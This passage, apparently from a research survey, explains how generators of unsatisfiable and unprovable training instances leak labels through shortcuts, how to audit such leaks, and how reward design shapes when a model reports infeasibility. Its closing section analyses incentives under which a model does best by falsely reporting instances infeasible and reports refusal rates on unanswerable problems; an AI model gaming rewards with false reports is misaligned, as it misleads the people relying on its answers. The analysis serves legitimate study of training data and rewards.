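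Uniform sampling also provides no labels. Impagliazzo and Levin distinguish between generating problems that are hard for others and generating problems that are hard for oneself. The random bits used to generate an instance can contain more information than the instance does, as the secret x does above. Someone who draws a formula uniformly at random has no such advantage and must solve it like everyone else.

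A fast generator can therefore label hard instances only if it has information that the published instance hides. *On Generating Hard Instances of Problems in NP* describes a generator that supplies a solution with each instance and is secure against every polynomial-time attacker if any such generator is. That generator produces only solvable instances, however. Nobody has ruled out that random instances are hard while every fast generator that labels its instances correctly produces easy ones. In that case one-way permutations would not exist, and correct labels for hard instances would require a slow solver.

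## Do trained models reason, or recognise the generator?

A model that labels every test instance correctly may have learned to find contradictions, or only to recognise how its training generator makes them. New instances from the same generator can't show which it learned, because both kinds of model would score well on them. Instances from another generator can help, because whether a formula has a solution doesn't depend on how it was produced. A model with a correct method should do about as well on these instances if they are of the same size and difficulty.

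### Three contradictions learned by heart

Selsam and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture as NeuroSAT, their network that searches for solutions. Each unsatisfiable formula in its training data contained one of only three planted cores, with between three and nine clauses. Two of the cores were small pigeonhole contradictions. The generator produced one-edit pairs as follows:

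1. Pick a core and negate one literal so that it becomes satisfiable. For two pigeons and one hole, (a), (b), (not a or not b) can become (a), (b), (not a or b).
2. Add random clauses until the formula has no solution, then negate a literal in the last clause. This gives the SAT member.
3. Replace the repaired core with the original one. This gives the UNSAT member.

The network, NeuroUNSAT, labelled all the test formulas correctly. Unlike NeuroSAT, it found the core and then predicted "unsatisfiable" with high confidence. In a satisfiable formula, it checked the repaired core and detected that the match was inexact. The core's literals formed a separate cluster in the network's internal state 98% of the time.

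Selsam and colleagues believed that NeuroUNSAT was memorising the three cores, and they did not expect it to recognise others. This is plausible, since the test formulas contained the same cores as the training formulas. Testing it on a new core, such as four pigeons and three holes, would be more informative. The rule that NeuroUNSAT seems to have learned is correct for the three training cores, but it would probably miss every other contradiction.

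The experiment also reveals a weakness of one-edit pairs. The edit itself distinguishes the two members, even though no crude statistic does. If a generator makes only three kinds of edit, a model can get a perfect score by learning to recognise those three.

### Database queries from other sources

Yehuda and colleagues tested their argument about generators on database queries. One query is contained in another if, on every database, all its answers are also answers to the other. For example, "people who follow someone who follows them back" is contained in "people who follow someone". The certificate is a mapping from the variables of the broader query to those of the narrower one that preserves every condition. No such mapping exists in the opposite direction, so that instance is infeasible. A database in which Ann follows Bo and Bo follows nobody confirms this, because Ann is an answer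 only to the broader query.

Yehuda and colleagues' network did much worse on queries from other sources than on queries from the generator that produced its training data. They conclude that common ways of generating such data produce biased datasets, which lead practitioners to overestimate a model's accuracy.

A drop like this could also occur because queries from another source are longer or harder, or use combinations of conditions that the network has never seen. To attribute the drop to shortcuts, an experimenter has to keep the type and size of the problems the same and change only how often each problem appears.

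### One set of problems, two ways of sampling it

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses very simple logic problems. Each problem has a list of facts, such as "Alice is kind", a list of rules, such as "if kind and brave, then calm", and a query, such as "Is Alice calm?" The model has to decide whether the query follows from the facts and rules. If it doesn't, no proof exists and the proof task is infeasible. The problems use at most 30 adjectives, which carry no meaning, and at most 120 rules.

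A simple procedure called forward chaining decides every such problem. It applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until the query appears or nothing new follows. This takes little time, and the resulting labels are certain.

The model was BERT, an early language model that outputs an answer without writing out any steps. Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand to prove that it is large enough for the task. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. This hand-built version solved every problem of up to ten steps, while the training problems needed at most six.

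They then trained BERT on two samples of 560,000 problems each. The rule-first sampler draws facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The label-first sampler decides which statements are true and then draws rules consistent with those labels. Both samplers can produce every problem in the set, but with different probabilities. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps.

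| Training sample | Test sample | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Variant of label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

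The second row is hard to explain if the model has learned a correct method. It solves six-step problems from one sampler almost perfectly but does little better than guessing on six-step problems from the other, so the number of steps can't be the obstacle. Training on both samples did not fix this. Accuracy at six steps again fell almost to chance on the variant in the last row, which differs from the label-first sampler mainly in allowing more alternative proofs.

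### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to a basic property of proofs. Adding a rule or a fact can never make a provable statement unprovable, because the old proof still works. With everything else fixed, extra random rules can therefore only raise the chance that the query is provable. In the rule-first sample, about half the problems with 38 rules were provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. A model could therefore do better than guessing just by counting the rules.

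This shortcut comes from the problem itself and would appear even if the generator left no trace. Zhang and colleagues argue that it appears in any dataset not deliberately built to prevent it, and that there are countless statistics like it. The number of facts is informative in the same way as the number of rules. The average length of the rules is informative too, because rules with more conditions are less likely to apply. Combinations of these statistics are more informative than any one alone.

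To test the effect, they discarded problems until half of those with each number of rules were provable, so the rule count was no longer a clue. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only 7.3% were unprovable, so balancing them leaves 339. Keeping as many large problems as before therefore requires sampling far more at the start. Balancing counts up to 80 took ten times the usual number of problems, or 5.6 million, and going up to 110 would have taken more than a hundred times the usual number.

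Retraining on the balanced sample raised BERT's accuracy on label-first problems from 75.0% to 81.3% at five steps and from 57.3% to 68.1% at six. The remaining gap suggests that the model still relied on statistics other than the one that balancing removed.

The original model also did worse on balanced rule-first problems than on ordinary ones, scoring 88.3% instead of 95.5% at six steps. The retrained model scored lower on the balanced problems too, with 94.4% instead of 97.0%, so about a third of the original model's drop may have nothing to do with counting rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that only reliance on the rule count can explain the drop.

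Removing several statistics together quickly becomes impractical. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were provable. Restricting the average rule length to a narrow range raised this share to 97.5%, and also fixing the number of rules at 58 raised it to 99.1%. If a share *p* of a group is provable, the sampler must produce ½ ÷ (1 − *p*) times as many problems to balance the group without shrinking it. For these three groups, that is roughly 5.5, 20 and 56 times as many.

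### The same argument for clauses

These logic problems are formulas in a different notation. "If A and B, then C" is the clause (not A or not B or C), and a fact is a clause with one literal. Adding the negation of the query gives a formula that is unsatisfiable exactly when the query is provable. For example, the fact A, the rule "if A, then Q" and the query Q become the clauses (A), (not A or Q) and (not Q), which together have no solution.

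The rule-count argument therefore carries over directly. Adding clauses can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. This is why planting is safe, but it also means that when a generator adds random clauses one at a time over a fixed set of variables, the share of unsatisfiable formulas can only rise with the number of clauses. The number of clauses is then a clue to a random formula's label.

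Clause length matters, much as rule length does. A clause with two literals rules out a quarter of all assignments, while one with four rules out only a sixteenth. Other problems have similar clues. More inequalities make a linear program more likely to be infeasible, and more edges make a graph harder to colour. More actions make a planning task more likely to have a plan. Sliding-tile puzzles are an exception, because nothing can be added to a board.

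Balancing the number of clauses is easier than balancing the number of rules, as Zhang and colleagues had to do, because the generator can stay at the threshold. However, other statistics still predict the label there.

Away from the threshold, giving satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas the same clause count creates a different clue. Hardly any random formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses is unsatisfiable, so a generator has to plant contradictions to make half of them unsatisfiable. The clause count then doesn't predict the label, but the unsatisfiable formulas contain a kind of core that the satisfiable ones lack. Matching the planted formulas to a benchmark in other respects can still help, as matching the slack did for Gal and colleagues.

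### Flipping the label while keeping the counts

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, used the same kind of problems. They balanced depth and label by discarding problems, but balanced the other statistics by giving each problem a counterpart with similar counts and the opposite label.

To make a provable query unprovable, their generator removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left. At each step, it greedily picks the removal that best preserves the depth of the remaining derivations, and it usually adds a replacement afterwards. Suppose A is a fact and the rules are "if A, then B", "if B, then Q" and "if C, then D". Replacing "if B, then Q" with "if D, then Q" makes Q unprovable, because D depends on C and nothing proves C. The problem still has three rules, one of which concludes Q. Rule-first problems often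 need several removals because the query has several proofs.

In the other direction, the generator adds one rule that completes a proof of the required depth and deletes another rule that concludes the query. The table shows how strongly several statistics correlated with provability. A value of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means none.

| Sampler | Statistic | Original problems | Edited problems | Combined |
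|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Rule-first | Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 |
| Rule-first | Occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rule-first | Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Rule-first | Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |
| Label-first | Number of rules | 0.416 | −0.410 | 0.004 |
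| Label-first | Number of facts | −0.171 | 0.174 | 0.001 |
| Label-first | Ratio of rules to facts | 0.437 | −0.434 | 0.003 |

Seven of the eight correlations change sign in the edited problems, because the edit flips the label but barely changes the counts. A provable problem with 80 rules gets an unprovable counterpart with about 80 rules, so a high rule count is now associated with "unprovable". When the original and edited problems are combined, most of the correlations nearly cancel out. Only the ratio of rules to facts in the rule-first sample doesn't change sign. Its correlation stays negative in the edited problems and is −0.100 in the combined data.

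The original problems also show a limit of the rule-count argument. Provable queries tended to come with more facts than unprovable ones in the rule-first sample, but with fewer in the label-first sample. Adding a fact to a given problem can't invalidate a proof, but a sampler that produces more facts may also change other things about the problems. A model that learned from one sampler to use the number of facts as a clue would be misled by the other, which is one way accuracy like BERT's could collapse.

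Vompa and Tammet also found that the way earlier work balanced difficulty left a clue to the label. That work matched unprovable problems by how far a backward search from the query had to go. In random problems, this left the unprovable ones with mostly short forward derivations, so a model could guess the label from their length. Vompa and Tammet balanced the forward depth instead.

### What the balanced data changed

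Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on rule-first problems and tested them on problems from both samplers. The networks learned two tasks at once, giving an immediate verdict and writing out a derivation, and neither output could use the other. The table compares eight-layer networks trained on the same number of problems, with and without edited counterparts. Each figure is the average of three runs.

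| Test problems (up to 30 statements) | Output | Without counterparts | With counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first, up to 6 steps | Verdict only | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Label-first, up to 6 steps | Verdict only | 76.9% | 85.1% |
| Label-first, 7 to 12 steps | Verdict only | 54.5% | 61.9% |
| Label-first, up to 6 steps | Derivation | 91.4% | 93.7% |
| Label-first, 7 to 12 steps | Derivation | 71.8% | 77.9% |

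On problems from the training sampler, the counterparts made almost no difference, so an ordinary test set would not have shown the improvement. The runs varied a good deal and there were only three, so the gain from 76.9% to 85.1% could be chance. The gain on longer verdict-only problems is better supported, although 61.9% is a poor score.

The counterparts also changed the kind of mistakes in the networks' written derivations. Conclusions that didn't follow made up most of the mistakes without the counterparts, but were only about as common as missed conclusions with them. This matters for recognising infeasibility, because one conclusion that doesn't follow can make an unprovable query look provable.

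Balancing could also do harm when the networks were trained only to give verdicts. The simplest network scored 87.9% on the training sampler's problems and 56.8% on label-first ones. After training with counterparts, it scored 55.7% and 58.2%. Its original success had apparently come mostly from statistics that the counterparts made unreliable, and it learned almost nothing to replace them. A version that could see the whole problem at once, instead of only the text before each word, fell only from 89.2% to 83.3% on the training sampler's problems and rose from 56.8% to 65.6% on label-first ones.

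Learning to write derivations helped more than balancing did. Averaged over the network designs, it raised verdict accuracy on label-first problems of up to six steps by 18.9 points. Balancing with counterparts added 7.1 points for networks that also learned derivations, and nothing on average for those that did not.

With both counterparts and derivations, verdict accuracy on these label-first problems rose from 85.7% with eight layers to 96.6% with 16 and 100.0% with 128. Networks with 16 and 32 layers that had counterparts but no derivations scored only 53.9% and 61.6%. All the deepest networks trained on balanced data, so it's unclear how much the balancing contributed at that size.

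Vompa and Tammet could also read from the networks' internal states which intermediate statements were provable, and could do so more clearly in networks with more layers. This is some evidence of reasoning, because the information would be of little use for recognising the sampler. However, even the 128-layer network's verdicts were only 78.0% accurate on label-first problems with up to 60 statements and 7 to 12 steps, so its method did not fully extend to larger problems.

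Language models that reason in writing seem to depend less on such shortcuts. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored above 90% on problems from both samplers when it wrote out its steps. When open models of about that size had to answer immediately, their accuracy fell to chance on label-first problems of two or more steps. Newer models may do better, but the difference is a reason to be wary of training data that answers an infeasible instance with only the word "no".

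### Can balancing remove shortcuts that nobody has listed?

Zhang and colleagues think it is impossible to remove every statistical clue to the label, because statistics can combine in endless ways and some may be too complicated for a person to think of. Their own problems support this, since balancing the depth of the backward search left the forward depth as a clue. Vompa and Tammet's data still have a correlation of 0.131 between whether the query is provable and the number of rules that conclude it.

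Vompa and Tammet point out a less obvious shortcut in their own data. A model might learn to tell edited problems from original ones, perhaps by noticing odd replacement rules. It could then predict "provable" for original problems with many rules and "unprovable" for edited ones. In the label-first data, the overall correlation between rule count and provability is only 0.004 because the correlations in the two halves, each about 0.41 but in opposite directions, nearly cancel. A model that could separate the halves could use the full correlation in each.

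On the other hand, the large amount of computation that Zhang and colleagues calculated applies to balancing by discarding problems, and counterparts avoid it. Any statistic that an edit leaves unchanged has the same value in both members of the pair, even if nobody has thought of that statistic. Balancing a hundred such statistics therefore takes no more computation than balancing one. Vompa and Tammet produced all the counterparts in about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, while Zhang and colleagues took 20 hours on 40 cores to balance a single count over part of its range.

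A model may also become less likely to learn a shortcut even though the shortcut still works. If the two members of a pair have nearly equal counts, a weighted sum of those counts needs very large weights to separate them, and training methods usually penalise large weights. This favours other ways of telling them apart, but the argument covers only weighted sums, and a transformer can learn more complicated rules.

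Balancing can therefore remove unknown shortcuts that the edit doesn't affect, but it can't hide the edit itself. NeuroUNSAT got a perfect score on carefully paired formulas by recognising the edit. Using many kinds of edit would make them harder to memorise, and applying the same kinds in both directions would keep them from revealing the label. Eliminating every usable statistic is the wrong goal, because the cryptographic instances nearly do this and no model can learn from them.

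The success with facts and rules may not carry over to harder problems. Forward chaining is fast and always works on facts and rules, so a network that loses its shortcuts could learn it instead. No comparably fast method is known for formulas in general. If balancing removes the statistics that help a model give immediate verdicts on hard formulas, its accuracy may fall to chance. A model that can write out a long search or refutation can do better, but only on instances where the search is short enough to finish.

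## Tests that show whether the label leaks

A label leaks if someone can predict it without finding the reason for it. An auditor can look for leaks in the training data or test whether the trained model relies on one, and the results can differ. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), a classifier detected a real statistical signal in synthetic problems for reinforcement learning, but the model trained on them showed no measurable reliance on it. Testing the data takes fewer resources, so it makes sense to do that first.

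### Predicting the label from crude statistics

The simplest test discards almost everything about an instance:

1. Reduce each instance to a few numbers. For a formula, these could be the number of clauses, their average length, the share of negated literals and how often the busiest variables occur. For a graph, they could be the numbers of points and edges.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from these numbers.
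3. Measure its accuracy on new instances.
4. Remove one number at a time and retrain, to find out which ones carry the information.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies this test to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers to questions. Six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and hedging, were enough to label 68.9% of the answers correctly. Removing the count of negation words lowered this accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one percentage point.

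In the third step, both members of a one-edit pair belong in the same set. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the first will give the second the same label, which is wrong. Accuracy can then fall well below 50%.

High accuracy shows that the label can be predicted without solving the formula, but the generator may not be the cause, since Xu and colleagues' classifier was right about 70 to 75% of the time even on freely sampled formulas. An auditor should therefore run the same classifier on solver-labelled formulas of the same size and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy on the generator's formulas. Accuracy near 50% rules out only leaks that this classifier could have learned from the numbers it was given.

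### Hiding part of the instance

A second test keeps the instance but hides a part essential to the answer. It became well known through natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows, contradicts the premise or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often used words like "nobody" to create a contradiction.

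Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. On six, their model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, it scored 86.6% without the premises, above the best published result of 80.6%.

For infeasible instances, the auditor can hide:

- every "not" in a formula
- the right-hand sides of a linear program
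- the starting state of a planning task
- the axioms in a ScaleLogic problem, leaving only the candidate conclusions

A new model trained and tested on formulas with their signs hidden should do little better than guessing. On one-edit pairs that differ only in a sign, its accuracy must fall to 50%. On other datasets, it can score somewhat higher without a leak, because a formula with very few clauses is probably satisfiable whatever its signs are.

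A low score from a model given only part of the input doesn't prove that the label doesn't leak. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Neither word alone predicted the label, but the two together determined it. A model given both sentences could therefore get every answer right without understanding them, even though a model given only one could do no better than guess. They found a milder case in SNLI itself. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model from 70.1% to 74.6%, although the noun looked useless to a human reader.

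*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) addresses label leaks in a generator of reasoning tasks. Its mathematical guarantee covers only single observations, so the paper also simulates estimators designed to detect a leak across a whole batch.

Deleting the instances that the partial model gets right to fix a leak can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" makes the word a sign that the label is *not* "contradiction".

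### An audit of repeated triples

Gal and colleagues' generator puts all eight sign patterns over the same three variables into each unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula, which creates 28 pairs of clauses that share all three variables. The largest formulas in the middle level of the benchmark they imitate have 200 variables and 850 clauses. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three of 200 variables, and 850 clauses form 360,825 pairs. If every triple is equally likely, a random formula of this size contains about 0.27 such matching pairs on average.

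A program that reports "infeasible" whenever three clauses share a triple would be almost perfect on this generator's formulas, because only about one random formula in 17,000 contains such a triple. On the benchmark's own formulas, it would nearly always report "feasible" and score about 50%.

A test based on crude statistics, such as how often each variable occurs, could easily miss this leak. The core raises the expected number of occurrences of each of its three variables from about 13 to 21, but a random formula of this size already has about four variables that occur at least 21 times. A test that hides the signs of the literals would still expose the leak, because it shows which three variables appear together in each clause.

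One remedy is to plant seven of the core's eight clauses in each feasible formula, leaving out the one that the formula's reference assignment violates so that the other seven have a solution. The detector then reports both kinds of formula as infeasible. A better detector would look for all eight patterns, but finding them proves that the formula has no solution, so it would be detecting a very easy contradiction rather than a leak.

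The other remedy is to spread the contradiction over more variables. The six-clause contradiction from the beginning can serve as a skeleton:

(not v₁ or not v₂), (v₂ or v₃), (not v₃ or not v₁), (v₁ or v₄), (not v₄ or not v₅), (v₅ or v₁)

Clauses with two literals would stand out in a 3-SAT formula, so the generator replaces each clause (p or q) with four longer ones, using three new variables a, y and z:

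(p or z or a), (not z or q or a), (p or y or not a), (not y or q or not a)

If p and q were both false, the first two clauses would force a to be true and the last two would force it to be false. The four clauses therefore imply (p or q). Doing this six times gives a contradiction with 24 clauses and 23 variables in which no triple occurs twice.

The next detector can count pairs of clauses that share two variables. A random formula has about 162 such pairs and one with the spread core has about 186, which is enough to get roughly 83% of the labels right. Counting a more specific pattern works much better. In each group of four clauses, the variable a occurs in every clause, and the other four variables form a ring around it, with neighbours sharing a clause. Random formulas contain 0.007 of these rings on average, and the planted ones contain six.

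The generator can respond by planting rings in the feasible formulas too. Before spreading the skeleton, it changes the third clause to (not v₃ or v₁) and the sixth to (v₅ or not v₁). Setting v₁, v₃ and v₅ to true and the other two to false now satisfies all six clauses. The table shows how each detector would perform on a balanced set of formulas.

| Planted in infeasible formulas | Planted in feasible formulas | Detector looks for | Accuracy |
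|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clauses on one triple | Nothing | Three clauses on one triple | almost 100% |
| Eight clauses on one triple | Seven clauses on one triple | Three clauses on one triple | 50% |
| Eight clauses on one triple | Seven clauses on one triple | All eight sign patterns | almost 100% |
| Spread core | Nothing | Three clauses on one triple | about 50% |
| Spread core | Nothing | Many clause pairs with two common variables | about 83% |
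| Spread core | Nothing | A ring | 99.7% |
| Spread core | Spread core with changed signs | A ring | 50% |

Counting signs within the skeleton doesn't distinguish the two versions in the last case, because each variable occurs equally often with and without "not" in both. But in the infeasible version, v₁ implies "not v₁" and "not v₁" implies v₁, while in the feasible version each implies only itself. A detector that follows these implications is refuting the formula, which is what the model should learn to do. The model could still memorise these two skeletons, so the generator should also vary their length and shape.

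### Scoring both members of a pair

After training, one-edit pairs can test whether a model responds to the detail that changes the answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language tasks. Experts made small changes to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly.

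On NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, accuracy was 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited examples. The model got 30.1% of the contrast sets entirely right. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with 77.8% of the contrast sets entirely right. People did about equally well on original and edited reviews, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder.

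The joint score can be well below ordinary accuracy. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' study of formula pairs, a model labels every satisfiable formula correctly but only 60% of the unsatisfiable ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its joint score is 60%.

A high joint score means that the model detects the edit, but it may have learned only to recognise that kind of edit, as NeuroUNSAT did. Gardner and colleagues advise against including contrast sets in the training data for a similar reason. If the model was trained on pairs, the test should use kinds of edit that were not in the training data. A low score is also ambiguous because the formulas may be too hard, so the test should include small ones.

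Gardner and colleagues recommend manual editing because automatic edits that change the answer usually require a model that can already do the task. For small formulas, an exact solver can check the new label.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

This test looks for leaks without anyone having to guess what they are:

1. Choose at least three generators that work differently, such as one that plants contradictions, one that edits solvable instances and one that samples freely.
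2. Match the size of their instances, and the proof length where possible.
3. Train one model on each generator and test every model on all of them.
4. Record the accuracy on feasible and infeasible instances separately.
5. Keep one further generator for a final test, and don't use it to make any design decisions.

The model trained on the target generator is the baseline. If it scores 95% on that generator's instances while a model trained on another generator scores 60%, the instances are learnable, and the second model has learned something that doesn't transfer. Zhang and colleagues used this comparison in their experiments with BERT to rule out the number of proof steps as the explanation for the lower score.

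The separate scores for feasible and infeasible instances help identify the cause. A model that recognises only planted cores will label nearly all feasible instances from another generator correctly and mislabel nearly all infeasible ones. A model that answers "infeasible" whenever its search fails will tend to do the opposite.

Good results across all the generators tested are strong evidence against artifacts of a single generator, but not against shortcuts that work for all of them. For example, extra random clauses make a contradiction more likely in many generators. The quantity measured also matters. Gal and colleagues tested their network on one-edit formulas from the SR generator, but they measured how many clauses its proposed assignments satisfied, which is little evidence of whether it could recognise an infeasible formula.

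### Changes that must leave the answer alone

Some changes to a formula can't affect whether it has a solution. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) includes a proposition that this holds for rearranging the clauses, the variables or both. *LGMT* (2026) uses the same idea to test language models, which should give the same answer when names are changed consistently. An auditor can also repeat a clause, or swap x and "not x" throughout.

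Adding irrelevant clauses takes more care, because a satisfiable formula must still have at least one solution afterward. The safest choice is to add a satisfiable set of clauses that use only new variables.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* applies such changes to formulas with two literals per clause. Changing the order of the clauses had a statistically significant effect in every family of formulas, though in one family it helped. A 50-clause formula combined with a renamed copy of itself was about as hard as a formula with 100 different clauses, and the models rarely detected the repetition. Rewriting each clause as a paragraph of a story lowered accuracy by about 25 points, whereas six plain sentence templates gave similar results.

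These failures show that the models depend on how a problem is presented, but not necessarily that they use a shortcut, because longer or more obscure text is also harder for a model that works through the problem.

Consistent answers are not strong evidence either. NeuroUNSAT apparently memorised three cores, even though its answer can't depend on the names or order of the variables and clauses. Zhang and colleagues translated formulas into graph and packing problems, and most models gave matching answers for more than 80% of them, but a model that always answered "feasible" would have matched on all of them.

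A more informative change moves one suspected clue without changing the correct answer, which can show whether the model relies on that clue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) calls this method cue following. To test for the triple detector, an auditor can take a satisfiable formula with a known solution and make two versions. The first adds seven clauses on one triple, and the second adds seven clauses on different triples. The known solution must satisfy all the added clauses. If the model classifies only the first version as infeasible, it probably relies on repeated triples.

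### Accuracy as proofs get longer

Refuting a formula step by step takes more work when the shortest proof is longer, while a shortcut takes the same work regardless. The test is to plot accuracy against the length of the shortest proof while keeping the instance size constant. The skeleton in the audit suits this well because a version with *L* variables has *L* + 1 clauses, and filler can bring each instance up to the fixed size.

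*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* contains results for such contradictions, but the core and the filler grow together, so the results don't separate the effect of proof length from that of text length. The table shows how many of these infeasible formulas three open models recognised.

| Clauses | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
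| 5 | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 81.7% | 56.7% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 76.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

The first two curves look like the result of limited reasoning, but Llama's does not. Llama called 88.3% of the infeasible formulas satisfiable, and this default answer explains most of its curve.

If a model's accuracy stays level at a mediocre value as problems get harder, the label may be leaking. Xu and colleagues' classifier, for example, did not seem to get worse as the formulas became harder for solvers. Level accuracy near 100% could instead mean that the model solves the problems. Falling accuracy doesn't rule out a leak, because BERT's accuracy on problems from its training generator fell with depth even though it relied on statistical features.

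The amount of work a model reports doing is poor evidence. Zhang and colleagues prompted language models to report how many decisions they had made while solving each formula. The reported counts didn't peak where formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, as a real solver's count does.

### Demanding the core or the proof

In the most direct test, the model gives a certificate with each answer and a program checks the certificate. Asking only for an unsatisfiable core is a weaker test, because a model can name every clause in an unsatisfiable formula and always be right. The auditor has to limit the size of the core or also ask for the proof steps.

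A model can label formulas correctly but justify those labels very poorly. In one family of satisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B labelled every formula correctly but gave a valid assignment for only 8.3% of them. The same gap could exist for infeasible formulas, where many tests require only a label.

No false infeasibility report can pass this test, but a valid certificate proves only that its own instance is infeasible. A model that had learned only to find eight clauses on one triple could write a correct proof for every infeasible formula from Gal and colleagues' generator. The test is therefore much stronger on instances from a generator that the model has not seen. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the model guessed, since the proof may be too long for it to write.

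### What passing every test leaves open

Suppose a flaw in a generator gives every infeasible formula an even number of "not"s and every feasible one an odd number. A classifier that only adds weighted counts can't separate even from odd. If the auditor hides one clause that is equally likely to contain an odd or even number of "not"s, the rest of the formula doesn't reveal the label. A model that learned the rule would label both formulas correctly in every pair that differs by one sign, because changing a sign switches the count between even and odd. Testing the model on formulas from another generator would expose the rule, unless that generator had the same flaw.

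Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way to cheat, because a complete list of tests would amount to a program that solves the task. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a model is wrong near a given example, but not that it is right.

A weak detector can miss leaks that a stronger model would exploit. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected so that a set of simple classifiers couldn't spot them. BERT, a much stronger model, then solved the dataset easily, and Feng and colleagues suggest that artifacts may have remained. An auditor could use a detector as powerful as the model that will learn from the data. But if that detector succeeds, the auditor can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it found a shortcut or solved the problems.

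## How many infeasible instances to mix in, and what to reward

Even when the labels don't leak, whoever trains the model must still choose what share of instances to make infeasible and how much to reward each kind of answer. Together, these choices determine how sure the model must be that no solution exists before saying so increases its expected reward.

### When a report pays

Suppose a model has worked on an instance for a while and puts the probability that it is infeasible at *q*. If the instance is feasible, the model will solve it with probability *s*. A correct solution earns 1, a correct infeasibility report earns *r*, a false infeasibility report costs *c*, and a wrong solution earns nothing. The average rewards are:

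- for attempting a solution, (1 − *q*)*s*
- for reporting infeasibility, *qr* − (1 − *q*)*c*

Reporting pays more when *qr* > (1 − *q*)(*s* + *c*), which is the same as

*q* > (*s* + *c*) / (*r* + *s* + *c*)

Peng and colleagues use this calculation to justify their penalty for false reports. With *r* = 1 and a weak model that solves a tenth of the feasible instances (*s* = 0.1), the threshold without a penalty is only 0.09, so the model does best by reporting an instance as infeasible even when it considers the instance 90% likely to be feasible. A penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.375. A strong model loses more by not trying, so with *s* = 0.9 the threshold is 0.47 without the penalty and 0.58 with it.

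Without a penalty, and with equal rewards for solutions and correct reports, the threshold is *s*/(1 + *s*), which is never above one half. Shi and colleagues used a reward of this form. If reporting infeasibility should be worthwhile only above 90% certainty, *s* + *c* must equal 9*r*, so with *r* = 1 the penalty *c* has to be between 8 and 9.

The mixture matters because it sets the starting value of *q*. Suppose the model notices a feature that is nine times as likely to appear in an infeasible instance as in a feasible one. If half of the instances are infeasible, the odds become 9 to 1, so *q* is 90%. If only one in twenty is infeasible, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 9 to 19, so *q* is 32%. A model that learned from the balanced mixture to report infeasibility whenever it sees this feature would be wrong about two times in three on the second mixture.

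In principle, the penalty can make up for an unrealistic mixture. With *s* = *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, reporting infeasibility has the higher expected reward in a balanced mixture whenever the evidence is likelier under infeasibility than under feasibility, while in the one-in-twenty mixture it must be more than 19 times likelier. Raising the penalty to 18.5 would set the same 19-times threshold in the balanced mixture, although penalties that large can cause other problems in training.

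A feasible instance has no refutation, so a valid refutation makes *q* equal to 1 whatever the share of infeasible instances in the mixture. That share therefore matters most for models that judge feasibility from a general impression.

### Balanced, realistic, paired or graded

Shi and colleagues tested the mixture most directly, replacing 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of their training problems with unanswerable versions. At 1%, the models refused barely more often than at 0%. Qwen2.5-7B refused about 80% of unanswerable problems at 10%, and about 95% at 30% and 50%. The refusal rate of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed near 15% until the share reached 30%, then jumped to 90%. The best share probably depends on the model.

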